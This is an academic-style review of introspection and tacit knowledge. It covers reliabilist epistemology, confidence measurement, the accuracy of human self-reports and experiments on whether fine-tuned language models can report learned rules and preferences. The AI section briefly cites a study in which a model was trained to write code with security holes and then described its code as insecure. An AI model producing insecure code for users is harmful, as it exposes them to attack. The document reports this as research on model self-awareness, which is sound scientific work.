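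This reply deals easily with some of BonJour's other clairvoyants. Casper has often tested his power and failed to confirm it, and Maud's friends have given her overwhelming evidence that clairvoyance does not exist. Norman is a harder case because BonJour stipulated that he has no evidence either way. In 1986, Goldman questioned whether that was possible. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would expect to have noticed unexplained beliefs that later checks confirmed. He has noticed none, which is evidence that he is not clairvoyant.

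Beddor tests the idea with Baby Norman, a baby in a cot who believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to notice a lack of confirmation, and Beddor is inclined to call his belief justified. An internalist could answer that babies seem reasonable only because nobody expects them to reflect. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) rejects several other reliabilist replies and also favours an explanation in terms of defeat. Egeland's *The Problem with Trusting Unfamiliar Faculties* (2020) defends the internalist use of such cases to show that facts about justification must be accessible to the believer.

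Goldman had already proposed in 1979 that a belief is defeated if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. Dina's belief is defeated on this account because she could have believed the member of staff. But if the exhibition's curator then tells her that the member of staff has confused this sculpture with another, believing the member of staff is still a generally reliable process and is still available to her. Goldman's account therefore wrongly implies that her belief remains defeated. Reliabilists need a better account of evidence before they can use defeat to explain Norman's case.

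### What a history of feedback adds

A trained chick sexer may be unable to name her cue, but unlike Norman, she has had feedback on her judgements. That feedback has adjusted them towards the truth, so her accuracy is no accident. It has also given her evidence that she is reliable, since she heard the answer after each chick and could notice that she was usually right.

If one of the amnesic patients who learned to predict the weather from cards had reached 98% accuracy but remembered none of her training, Lyons could still count her beliefs as justified, because learning had shaped her ability. BonJour could not, because on his view feedback helps to justify a belief only if the judge can use it as evidence, and she would have no access to her successes.

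Suppose a surgeon copied everything the patient had learned into someone who had never seen the cards. The two would make the same predictions, and neither could defend them. Lyons's condition would distinguish between them, though Noramoon's case suggests that it should not. They would differ more clearly if the patient kept receiving feedback and the other person did not, because only the patient would adapt if the cards began to predict different weather. A sexer whose feedback stopped years ago can no longer adapt in this way, and in that respect she resembles Truetemp.

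Besides having training that Norman lacks, a sexer can see the chick. *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* considers an imaginary patient who spontaneously forms beliefs about objects in a part of the visual field where he consciously sees nothing. On this view, his beliefs are unjustified because he has no conscious experience of the objects, however good his unconscious information about them. By that standard, a sexer is better placed than Norman even without considering her record. But her experience must still support the belief that the chick is male, and a beginner can see the same bead without knowing what it indicates.

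### Brandom's community of judges

Brandom agrees with reliabilists that a sexer who has no reasons can know that a chick is male. He explains this in terms of the person who credits her with knowledge. A hatchery manager who considers her reliable is willing to infer that a chick is male from her saying so. She may be unable to defend her verdict, but he can defend it by pointing to her reliability.

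Brandom denies that everyone could be in the sexer's position. He thinks that in a community where nobody could give reasons for anything, nobody could draw the manager's inference or have any beliefs. Iron reliably rusts in damp air, and a parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things, but neither believes anything, because neither can tell what follows from its response or what would count against it. When the sexer says "male", she expresses a belief because she understands, for instance, that a male will never lay an egg.

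This argument depends on a demanding idea of belief. Young children and many animals seem to know what is in front of them, although they can't give reasons. Brandom can say that they only respond reliably, as the parrot does, but many reliabilists would take this as a sign that his standard is too high.

They can also object that the manager merely discovers a reliability the sexer already had. Brandom bases his answer on a well-known example of Goldman's, in which Henry looks at a real barn in an area full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road. If such façades fill his county but are rare in the rest of the state, Henry is a reliable judge of barns across the state as a whole but not within the county. Brandom argues that no natural fact determines which area counts, so someone has to choose.

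In epistemology, the generality problem is the difficulty of choosing how to describe a process, and it arises for real chick sexers too. Biederman and Shiffrar's professionals were far more accurate at work than on pictures selected for difficulty, so their reliability depends on which cases are counted. A reliabilist can admit that people choose which chicks to count and still insist that how often a sexer is right about those chicks does not depend on anyone's endorsement.

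### Sosa and Burge

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is apt only if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. A skilful shot is not apt if it hits only because one gust of wind blew it off course and another blew it back. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and Sosa calls this animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt.

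A sexer with no view of her own ability can therefore have animal knowledge that a chick is male. She can begin to gain reflective knowledge by studying her record. In earlier work Sosa also required some understanding of how the belief comes about, and a sexer who is wrong about which sense she uses would lack this. The distinction preserves what both sides find plausible, but an internalist may object that "animal knowledge" is just another name for reliability.

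In *Entitlement*, Tyler Burge uses "warrant" for the quality a belief needs to be knowledge. He distinguishes two kinds: justification, which is warrant through reason, and entitlement, which is warrant without it. Most beliefs that come directly from perception have only entitlement. Burge thinks philosophers have long described such beliefs as more intellectual than they are, partly because they wanted to answer the sceptic, who doubts that anyone knows anything about the world.

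An entitlement still requires a competence that tends, and not by accident, to connect beliefs of that kind with the facts that make them true, so a run of true beliefs is not enough. Burge also regards warrant as a standard that cannot be reduced to anything simpler, whereas Goldman wanted to explain justification without using any such notion. Burge's main examples are perceptual beliefs, but he extends the idea to recognising an X-ray machine by looking at it, which seems similar to recognising a male chick. It is less clear whether Truetemp has a competence or only the thermometer in his head does.

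Burge also gives an example that shows the limits of a good record. Someone who knows that nine-tenths of the balls in a draw are red has warrant to believe that the first ball will be red, but may not know this even if the belief is true. A manager who knows only that 98% of the chicks in a box are male is in the same position when judging any one of them. A sexer who relied on her record alone would also be reasoning statistically, but her verdict has a further basis because the bead of this particular chick caused it.

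### Bootstrapping

If a judge can know things without first knowing that she is reliable, she may be able to learn too easily that she is reliable. Jonathan Vogel raised this problem in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). In his example, a driver named Roxanne trusts her petrol gauge, which works well, though she has no evidence that it does. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right on this occasion. After many such occasions, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Looking at the gauge, believing it and generalising from many cases all seem to be reliable processes, so reliabilism appears to imply that she now knows the gauge is reliable, even though she has never checked the tank.

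In *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), Stewart Cohen extended the objection to any theory on which a source such as sight can give a person knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. On such a theory, someone who sees a red table could infer that it isn't a white table under red lights, although it would look the same if it were.

A trainee chick sexer could make Roxanne's mistake. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is skilled, and right about 95% of chicks, or that she is guessing, and right about 50%. She writes down verdicts on ten chicks and marks each one against her own belief about the chick. She scores ten out of ten. If these were real successes, the odds that she is skilled would go up by a factor of

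(0.95 / 0.50)¹⁰ ≈ 613

and her confidence that she is skilled would rise from 50% to 99.8%. But a guesser who marked her own work in this way would also score ten out of ten. The result was certain whether or not she was skilled, so it should leave the odds where they were.

The hatchery could instead rear the ten chicks until the males' combs appear. The odds would rightly rise by a factor of 613 if the combs matched all ten verdicts, and fall by a factor of about 4,000 if they matched only five. This feedback avoids the problem because whether a chick grows a comb doesn't depend on what the trainee said about it, so the test could have shown that she was wrong.

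Bootstrapping would also spoil the calibration of a system that learns without forming beliefs about itself. Suppose the sexer who is right about 84% of chicks, and is calibrated with a slope of 2, learns from her own verdicts instead of feedback. For a chick with x = 1.5, she gives a 95% probability of male and then counts "male" as the right answer. The error, y − p, is 0.05, so the slope rises. For a chick with x = −0.2, she gives a 40% probability of male and counts "female" as right. The error is −0.40, and multiplying it by the negative x raises the slope again. Every chick raises the slope, so her confidence climbs towards 100%, but her verdicts stay the same and she is still right about only 84% of chicks. Feedback about the chicks' real sex would bring the slope back towards 2.

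She could do a little better on her own by judging the same chicks twice without looking at her first answers. If the answers often differed, she would know something was wrong. But agreement would prove little, because people can repeat their mistakes, as Biederman and Shiffrar's uninstructed novices largely did.

Outside feedback is only as reliable as its source. If a master misjudges a rare type of chick, his apprentice will learn to misjudge it too, and the two will agree. Combs are a better check because they do not depend on how either person reads a bead. A sceptic can still ask how anyone knows that eyesight is good enough to recognise a comb, and any answer will rely on some source that nobody has checked independently. If people had to establish that every source was reliable before using it, they could never begin. This is why Cohen's problem troubles internalists too. Burge denies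 that entitlement to perceptual beliefs commits anyone to an unacceptable way of proving perception reliable.

### The confident, reliable and silent judge

Suppose a chick sexer trained on chicks that the hatchery later reared. She is right about 98% of them and her confidence is well calibrated, but she cannot say which cues she uses. She has also forgotten her training and never seen her record. Under Goldman's original principle, her beliefs are justified unless something she has learned counts against them. Lyons can agree, because she acquired the ability by learning. Burge could call her entitled to her verdicts, and Sosa could credit her with animal knowledge. Brandom would allow that she knows, as long as someone else can endorse the inference from her verdicts to the sex of the chicks.

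BonJour would say that she does not know, even though her confidence is a good guide to when she is right. From her own point of view, that confidence could be as arbitrary as Norman's hunch. She would need some reason to think that she tends to be right when she feels sure. The hatchery's records could give her one, though she would learn nothing from them about the cue.

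## What people can report about their confidence and their reasons

Someone who has just made a judgement may be able to report how sure she is but not what she relied on, or the reverse. Native speakers of English are certain that "the big red barn" sounds right and "the red big barn" sounds wrong, but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives. Psychologists have mostly used different tasks to study reports of confidence and reports of reasons.

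### Artificial grammars

Much of the research on confidence uses a task that Arthur Reber introduced in 1967. Reber made strings of letters from an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows that are labelled with letters. Following the arrows from the entrance to the exit spells out a grammatical string. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, gives "xmmxrvm" and "vttvtrm" as examples from one such grammar. Participants first memorise some strings without knowing that they follow rules. The experimenter then tells them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asks which new strings obey them. People typically get 60–70% right, where guessing would give 50%, and can say little about the rules.

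People who can't describe the grammar don't necessarily have tacit knowledge of it. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters could judge whether whole strings were grammatical almost as well as people who had studied the strings themselves. Learners could also recognise which pairs they had seen. Someone who can't describe Reber's diagram may therefore never have learned it, and may be relying on letter pairs that she could pick out from a list.

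In *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically*, Dienes, Altmann and colleagues (1995) asked participants how sure they were after each string, on a scale that started at a pure guess, instead of asking them about rules. They proposed two tests for knowledge that people do not know they have. The guessing criterion is met if people score above chance on the strings where they say they are guessing. The zero-correlation criterion is met if they score above chance overall but are no more accurate when they feel confident than when they don't. Across five experiments, participants did well even when they thought they were guessing.

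*Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment in which learners met both criteria. When the ten learners said they were literally guessing, they were right about 65% of the time, and their confidence had no significant relation to their accuracy. But the 95% interval for the 65% runs from about 51% to 79%, because there were so few learners and they differed so much from one another. An experiment this small could also easily miss a real relation between confidence and accuracy.

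People may also say "guess" when they mean "not very sure", and a larger sample would not fix this problem. Suppose the chick sexer who is right about 84% of birds, and whose confidence is perfectly calibrated, says "guess" whenever she thinks her chance of being right is below 75%. About 63% of her "guesses" will be right, so by the guessing criterion she has unconscious knowledge, even though she knows exactly how good her chances are. Psychologists call this the criterion problem, because the result depends on where she sets her threshold for claiming to know.

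### Measuring insight separately from skill

The zero-correlation criterion works better for cautious people, because even with a cautious threshold, their confident answers are more accurate than their guesses. But how much more accurate they are depends on how hard the task is. In signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime") measures how well an observer can tell two kinds of thing apart. It is the distance between the average evidence for each kind, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The sexer's two averages are 2 apart and her noise has a standard deviation of 1, so her d′ is 2.

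Suppose she says she is confident whenever the evidence is more than 1 away from her criterion. She will be right 96% of the time when confident and 72% when not, a gap of 24 percentage points. An observer with a d′ of 0.5 who followed the same rule would be right 68% and 56% of the time, a gap of 12 points. Both use all their evidence when they report their confidence, but the second appears to have half as much insight.

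Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction in 2012. They take a person's confidence reports and calculate what d′ an ideal observer would need to separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. They call the result meta-d′. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ shows how much of the evidence behind her judgements is also available to her confidence:

efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

The sexer's efficiency would be 0.5 if her confidence separated her right answers from her wrong ones only as well as the confidence of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would. An efficiency of 1 means she uses all the evidence, and 0 means her confidence contains no information about when she is right. Efficiency can exceed 1 if she learns something after answering, such as that she pressed the wrong button.

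In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) looked for an extreme case of this last kind: people whose confidence was informative even though their judgements were no better than chance. They pooled data from eight artificial-grammar experiments, in which 450 students had each judged 60 or 64 strings. Because some low scorers are merely unlucky, they selected students who had done no better than chance on the first three-quarters of the strings and analysed only the last quarter. These 33 students still could not tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Yet they were right 9 percentage points more often when they had some confidence than when they had none, about the same difference as among 165 students who had learned the grammar.

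Standard signal detection theory does not allow this. If a judgement and the confidence in it both come from the same evidence, and that evidence is unrelated to the right answer, confidence should not predict whether the judgement is right. Scott and colleagues suggest that some process may detect a mistake too late to change the answer but in time to lower confidence. But their participants took as long as they liked over each answer, and earlier work had found no significant benefit from rating confidence after the judgement instead of at the same time.

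The result needs to be replicated before it can overturn the theory. Each person contributed only about 15 strings, and the effect only just reached statistical significance. Unexpectedly, it arose because guesses were wrong more often than right, while confident answers were at chance. Meta-d′ was 1.10 in this group, but efficiency (meta-d′ divided by d′) would be meaningless because d′ was close to zero.

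### Blindsight and betting

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, but can guess well about objects they deny seeing. Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues named the condition in the 1970s. Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is* describes one of the best-studied patients, known as GY, who reports no vision on his right side.

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked GY to bet on his guesses. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) describes the method, in which a person makes a decision and then bets money on it, winning the stake if the decision was right and losing it if it was wrong. People who know they are usually right should bet as much as they can. GY detected targets on his blind side well above chance, but often bet low when he was right. People who had learned an artificial grammar also failed to win as much as they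 could have from their correct answers.

Koch, in *Betting on Consciousness*, thinks that bets disturb a person's awareness less than questions that make her examine it. *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* disputes the original claim that they measure awareness directly. A patient might see something faintly and still not know that his guesses are good. For research on tacit knowledge, that objection matters less than the criterion problem, which betting does not remove. Suppose that losing a pound hurts someone twice as much as winning one pleases her. Adding a pound to her stake is worthwhile only if

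p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means that p, her probability of being right, must be above two-thirds. She could know that she is right 60% of the time and still bet low every time.

Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, designed a bet that does not depend on a person's threshold. A faint striped patch, tilted left or right, appeared for a few hundredths of a second between bursts of visual noise. The same sequence without the patch came before or after it. Observers had to judge the tilt both times and then bet on the judgement they trusted more, so a cautious observer could not bet low on both. An observer with something like blindsight would judge the real patch better than chance but bet on the blank as often as on the patch.

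Peters and Lau tested nine observers with normal vision, each for at least 2,600 trials, and found no sign of this pattern. As soon as people could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the real patch more often than on the blank. When they were 75% accurate, they bet on the real patch only 69% of the time. Peters and Lau calculated that an ideal observer would fall short in much the same way, because noise in the blank sequence sometimes looks more convincing than the patch, so the shortfall need not mean that people were partly unaware of what they saw.

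In an informal survey by Peters and Lau, 94% of respondents believed in subliminal perception, but 64% did not think anyone had convincingly demonstrated it. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* lists other studies in which people's reports of what they saw matched what they could detect. Peters and Lau tested only people with intact brains, so this evidence doesn't show that GY was aware of his targets. It also doesn't settle the question for artificial grammars. A comparable test would pair each new string with one in unfamiliar symbols, which participants could only guess about, and ask them to bet on one of the two judgements.

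### Explaining one's own behaviour

People seldom say they are guessing when asked for their reasons; they usually give an answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that this answer often has little to do with what influenced them. In their best-known experiment, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it.

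People also reported influences that had no effect. In another study, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no measurable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact.

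Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by applying a theory about what usually causes such a response, not by remembering how they reached it. The theory is often one shared by everyone around them. For example, a squalid detail seems likely to make a sad scene sadder, whereas a stocking's place on a table seems irrelevant to its quality. The best evidence is that students who had not read the crib description predicted almost exactly the effects the readers reported.

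A shared theory will often be right, and a report based on it will then be faithful, meaning that it matches the person's actual behaviour. But the report is not grounded, because the process it describes did not cause the report. Introspection in the ordinary sense means giving a report that is both faithful and grounded, so accuracy alone cannot show that introspection has occurred.

### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

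Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also granted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of an item's position to avoid looking silly. They had not tested whether people would report their reasons more accurately if interrupted in the middle of a decision or told to attend to how they were making it.

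Group averages also do not show which individuals were influenced. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. The pairs raised the average rate of intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. About half of those answers would therefore have been given without the pairs, and a student who said she named Tide because it was the best-known detergent might have been right. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller also criticised the statistics in 1978. When they reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

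The shoppers may even have been right about why they chose their stockings. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people look from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen more. A shopper who does this, and slightly prefers each new pair to the one before, will choose the right-most pair because it seems best to her. Newell and Shanks argue that position then affects which comparisons she makes, but that she does not base her choice on it.

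*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. This defends introspection by narrowing what it is expected to reveal. If a bank wants to know whether postcode affects its loan officer's decisions, it is asking about causes, and her sincere account of how she thought about each applicant might not reveal them.

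### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to test people's explanations of their choices without knowing the real causes. In an experiment published in 2005, they showed people photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. On a few trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of these swaps and explained a choice they had not made. Some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

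The researchers called this choice blindness. The explanations were confabulations, sincere accounts of a choice the participants had not made, so they cannot have been based on the original choice. *People confabulate with high confidence* notes that later experiments found the same effect with economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements.

Choice blindness shows that people can unknowingly build a plausible reason from whatever is in front of them, but not how often they do this when nobody has swapped the photographs. Someone who barely preferred one face may have had little to remember, and *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident confabulation to decisions with weak internal support. Someone with strong reasons might notice the swap and report those reasons correctly.

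### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

One choice gives an experimenter very little to check an explanation against. Policy capturing uses many, like the regression on the loan officer's decisions. A judge, such as a doctor, assesses perhaps 100 cases, and the researcher fits an equation to the results:

judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a cue, measured on a common scale, and each b is its fitted weight. The judge then says how much each cue mattered, for instance by dividing 100 points among them, and the researcher compares the two sets of weights. Researchers now use the same method with language models.

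Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and concluded that judges overestimate the weight they give to minor cues and underestimate how much they depend on a few major ones. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), Harries found a milder version of this in British family doctors deciding whether to prescribe drugs to imaginary patients. The doctors had 12 or 13 cues for each patient, but only about four influenced the average doctor. The weights they stated matched the weights fitted to their decisions moderately well, though they overrated certain cues. They also agreed with one another more in what they said than in what they did, as one would expect if they were partly repeating a shared theory.

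Harries counted a cue as used only if its fitted weight differed significantly from zero. A cue with a small effect can easily fail that test, so some doctors may have been right that they used cues that seemed to have no influence. But she rejected the idea that the linear equation had created the whole mismatch.

In another study, thirty doctors had to choose which facts about each patient to uncover before making a decision. According to Harries, the importance doctors said they gave each fact corresponded more closely to which facts they looked up than to which facts changed their decisions. A doctor who always checks a patient's blood pressure may remember doing so and call it important, even if the result seldom affects her decision. Her report would then be based on what she paid attention to, but would be wrong about what she used to decide.

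People may also know how much weight they give each cue without being able to put a number on it. In 1989 Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty showed students several sets of weights, some fitted to their own judgements and some to other people's, and many of the students recognised their own. But recognition is an easy test, because a student could pass it by knowing only that she gave one cue unusually high weight.

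*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test with 32 family doctors. They were no better at recognising the weights they had stated than the weights fitted to their decisions. A doctor's failure to recognise her fitted weights is therefore poor evidence that she lacks insight, because she may have just as much trouble recognising the weights she stated.

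### Choosing a home

Most policy-capturing studies assume that people add up weighted cues. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that this assumption made participants in earlier studies look less self-aware than they were, because many people take short cuts. Someone who decides by size alone, for example, may give a correct description of her method that doesn't match an equation that spreads weight over several cues.

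Morris and colleagues recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent or, in the third study, between two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. They knew they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

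Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said whether they had used only one attribute, whether they had given all the relevant attributes equal weight, and whether they had noted only which option was better on each attribute, ignoring by how much. The researchers fitted models with different combinations of these shortcuts to each person's choices. Only 40% of participants seemed to have used the full weighted sum.

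| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The chance level for the bottom row was about 17%. The correlations surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists' average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. But they predicted almost exactly the share of people who would describe their whole method correctly.

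To test whether participants were only inferring their weights from their choices, the researchers showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger to infer the weights. The strangers' average correlations were lower, about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Participants therefore seem to have had privileged access, meaning they could use information about themselves that someone who saw only the options and choices didn't have.

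People could have that information without observing their own thinking. A woman who has lived beside a motorway may know before the experiment that she hates traffic, which a stranger would not know. Morris and colleagues tried to rule this out. They found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and that strangers were no more accurate when judging someone of similar age and background. They accept that these checks are not decisive. They suggest a better test would use a subtle visual cue to change people's choices in a way that nobody would predict, and see whether people can report the change.

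*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests another approach, which is to train people's attention with something unrelated to the choice, such as mindfulness meditation. If their reports then improved, the improvement could hardly come from having learned a better theory of how people choose homes.

### Why the results differ

Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that anyone might sensibly consider when choosing a home, while Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers about the position of items on a table. Both results could hold for the same person, who might know that she gave size twice the weight of the kitchen but sincerely deny that she tended to choose whichever home was on the left. Asking the shoppers about the right cue did not help them recognise its influence, because they had a theory that ruled it out.

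Timing matters too. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they think aloud, but tend to infer an answer when asked later why they did something. Asking promptly may also have helped in the weather prediction task. But Morris and colleagues waited until after the hundredth choice and still got accurate reports. Their participants had many more chances to notice what they were doing than a shopper who chose a single pair of stockings.

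The largest difference may be in how people acquired their weights. Someone choosing a home often begins with a preference she can already state, which then guides the choice. But a person learning from feedback may start without knowing which cue matters or having a word for it. *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures* reports how well 152 people learned to tell sounds apart by three different features, and whether they could state the rule afterwards.

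| Feature that distinguished the sounds | Learned to tell them apart | Could state the rule | Learned but could not state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pulses per second | 97% | 89% | 9% |
| Irregularity of the accents | 41% | 29% | 21% |
| Imbalance of the pulses | 12% | 5% | 11% |

Nearly everyone who learned to use the pulse rate could say so, perhaps because "faster" and "slower" are everyday words. Only half of those who learned to use the irregularity could state the rule, and almost none of those who learned to use the imbalance could. The last figure is the least certain because so few people scored at least 70%, which the researchers counted as having learned. Some of them may have reached that score by luck and had no rule to report.

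## Whether language models can state what they learned from examples

To test whether a language model can state what it has learned, an experimenter writes many labelled examples that follow a rule without stating it, fine-tunes the model on them, and checks that it follows the rule on new cases. The experimenter then asks the model what rule it follows, in a fresh context that contains neither the examples nor the model's earlier answers.

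If the training text stated the rule, the model could simply repeat it. If the experimenters did not check that the model's behaviour followed the rule, they might fault it for not reporting something it had never learned. If the model could still see its earlier answers, it could work out the rule from them, as any reader could. In a fresh context, it has to get the rule from its weights or guess it by common sense. The better experiments prevent such guessing by choosing the rule at random.

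### Rules that GPT-3 could follow but not state

An early study of this kind, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024), departed from the design by keeping the examples in the prompt. It mainly tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, which labelled strings of five words as true or false according to a hidden rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit".

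Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 was more than 90% accurate on only 5 of the 29 kinds of rule. Fine-tuning on 300 examples raised this to 20, and the researchers kept the ten kinds on which it made no mistakes. But ordinary strings can fit more than one rule. If the examples never include "DOG" in capitals, the model could be following a rule that counts it as "dog" or one that doesn't. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned GPT-3 on strings altered with misspellings, changed capitals or spaces within words. According to the paper's introduction, it then classified at least 95% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly, though the results section gives the figure only as more than 90%.

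When asked to state the rules in its own words, GPT-3 failed all 200 times. It was then trained on correct explanations of nine kinds of rule and tested on the tenth, with each kind held out in turn. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten kinds, and above 15% on only one. It did somewhat better when choosing between two explanations. After training on such choices, it beat chance on nine kinds of rule but exceeded 90% on only four.

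GPT-3 may not have been following exactly the intended rules. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of the training and then tested the model on it, the results depended heavily on the kind. GPT-3 scored above 90% on all ten rules with one kind, but on only three with another, which added formatting marks to the text. This can explain at most part of its failure to state the rules it followed, because the researchers would have accepted any statement that fitted its behaviour. GPT-3 also had little practice at answering questions of any sort, and ten kinds of rule are not many from which to learn how to explain rules.

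The prompt that asked for the rule still contained 32 labelled strings. The researchers found that a person needs only 16 to work out any of the rules, so GPT-3 failed even though it could have passed without knowing anything about itself. Without fine-tuning, and with 64 examples in the prompt, GPT-4 stated the rule 72% of the time for the three kinds of rule it classified best, compared with 7% for GPT-3. GPT-4's success is hard to interpret because it may have worked out the rule from the examples, as a person would.

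### Describing a trained tendency

In *Tell me about yourself*, published in January 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a broad tendency, such as taking the riskier of two options, without naming the tendency. They then asked the models about themselves in a fresh context. Models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking, and a model trained to write computer code with security holes described its code as insecure.

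The models may have had some access to what they had learned. But the training that changed their choices might also have changed how they described themselves, without either change causing the other. In ordinary text, people who take gambles also tend to call themselves bold, so a model that starts to write more like a gambler will both take more risks and call itself bolder.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) makes such a simple change look plausible. Its experiments used a rank-1 adapter, a form of fine-tuning that can only add a larger or smaller amount of one fixed pattern to a layer's output. One such adapter was enough to make a model describe its trained behaviour, and adding a single fixed pattern to the hidden state reproduced the whole behavioural effect. The patterns were also specific to each subject, which is evidence against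 models having a general ability to describe themselves.

If a single internal change of this kind produces both the risky choices and the word "risk-seeking", the report is grounded in a minimal sense, because it describes the change that caused it. But a single change is unlikely to let a model report a long list of separate quantities correctly.

### A hundred invented people

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked for such a list. They invented preferences for 100 agents, most of them named after famous characters, and gave each agent one kind of decision. For example, Macbeth always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The agent chose the option with the higher weighted sum of attribute values, each measured as a fraction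 of its range.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −40 for floor area and +80 for ceiling height, and two flats differ only in these features. The first flat is larger by half the range of floor areas, and its ceilings are higher by three-tenths of the range of ceiling heights. Its total is higher by −40 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.3 = 4, so Macbeth narrowly prefers it in spite of its size.

The researchers fine-tuned two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in all. The training data did not include the weights. The researchers then gave the models 50 new choices per agent and used regression to estimate the weights behind their answers, as in policy capturing with doctors. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences well.

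To get the reports, they told the model, in a separate context, to imagine making one of Macbeth's choices and to state only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They asked ten times for each agent and averaged the answers. The table shows how closely the stated weights matched the fitted ones.

| Model's training when it reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None on these agents | 0.10 | −0.01 |
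| Trained on the agents' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained on choices and on accurate reports about other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

As a rough guide, if the weights were normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean the model correctly stated whether an agent liked or disliked an attribute about 68% of the time. A correlation of 0.74 would raise that to 77%.

The top row is a control for guessing. Fine-tuning had not installed the random weights perfectly, so the models kept some of their original preferences, which might have been easy to guess. If guessing explained the fine-tuned models' reports, the original models should have guessed the same weights, but their answers were almost unrelated to those weights. The fine-tuned models also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same context.

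For the bottom row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports about 50 of the agents and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. Because this training included nothing about the tested agents, the models must already have had information about them that was missing from their earlier reports. By Shanks and St John's standard, the first report test was not sensitive enough.

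### Whether better reporting carries over

Plunkett and colleagues also tested whether the improvement extended to untrained preferences. They made up 100 new agents and had the models choose for them, so the choices reflected only the models' existing ideas, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. Training on reports about the original agents raised the match between stated and fitted weights from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

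This is encouraging, but the new agents' preferences were not random. A model can use the same common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to state his tastes, and the training may have taught it to express that common sense more consistently. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) shows how such gains can mislead. After fine-tuning on self-prediction, models described their own behaviour more accurately on one test. But a predictor that used only the average behaviour of other models also improved, because fine-tuning had made each model more typical. Only improvement beyond that predictor's is specific to the model, and Plunkett and colleagues' transfer test did not include this comparison.

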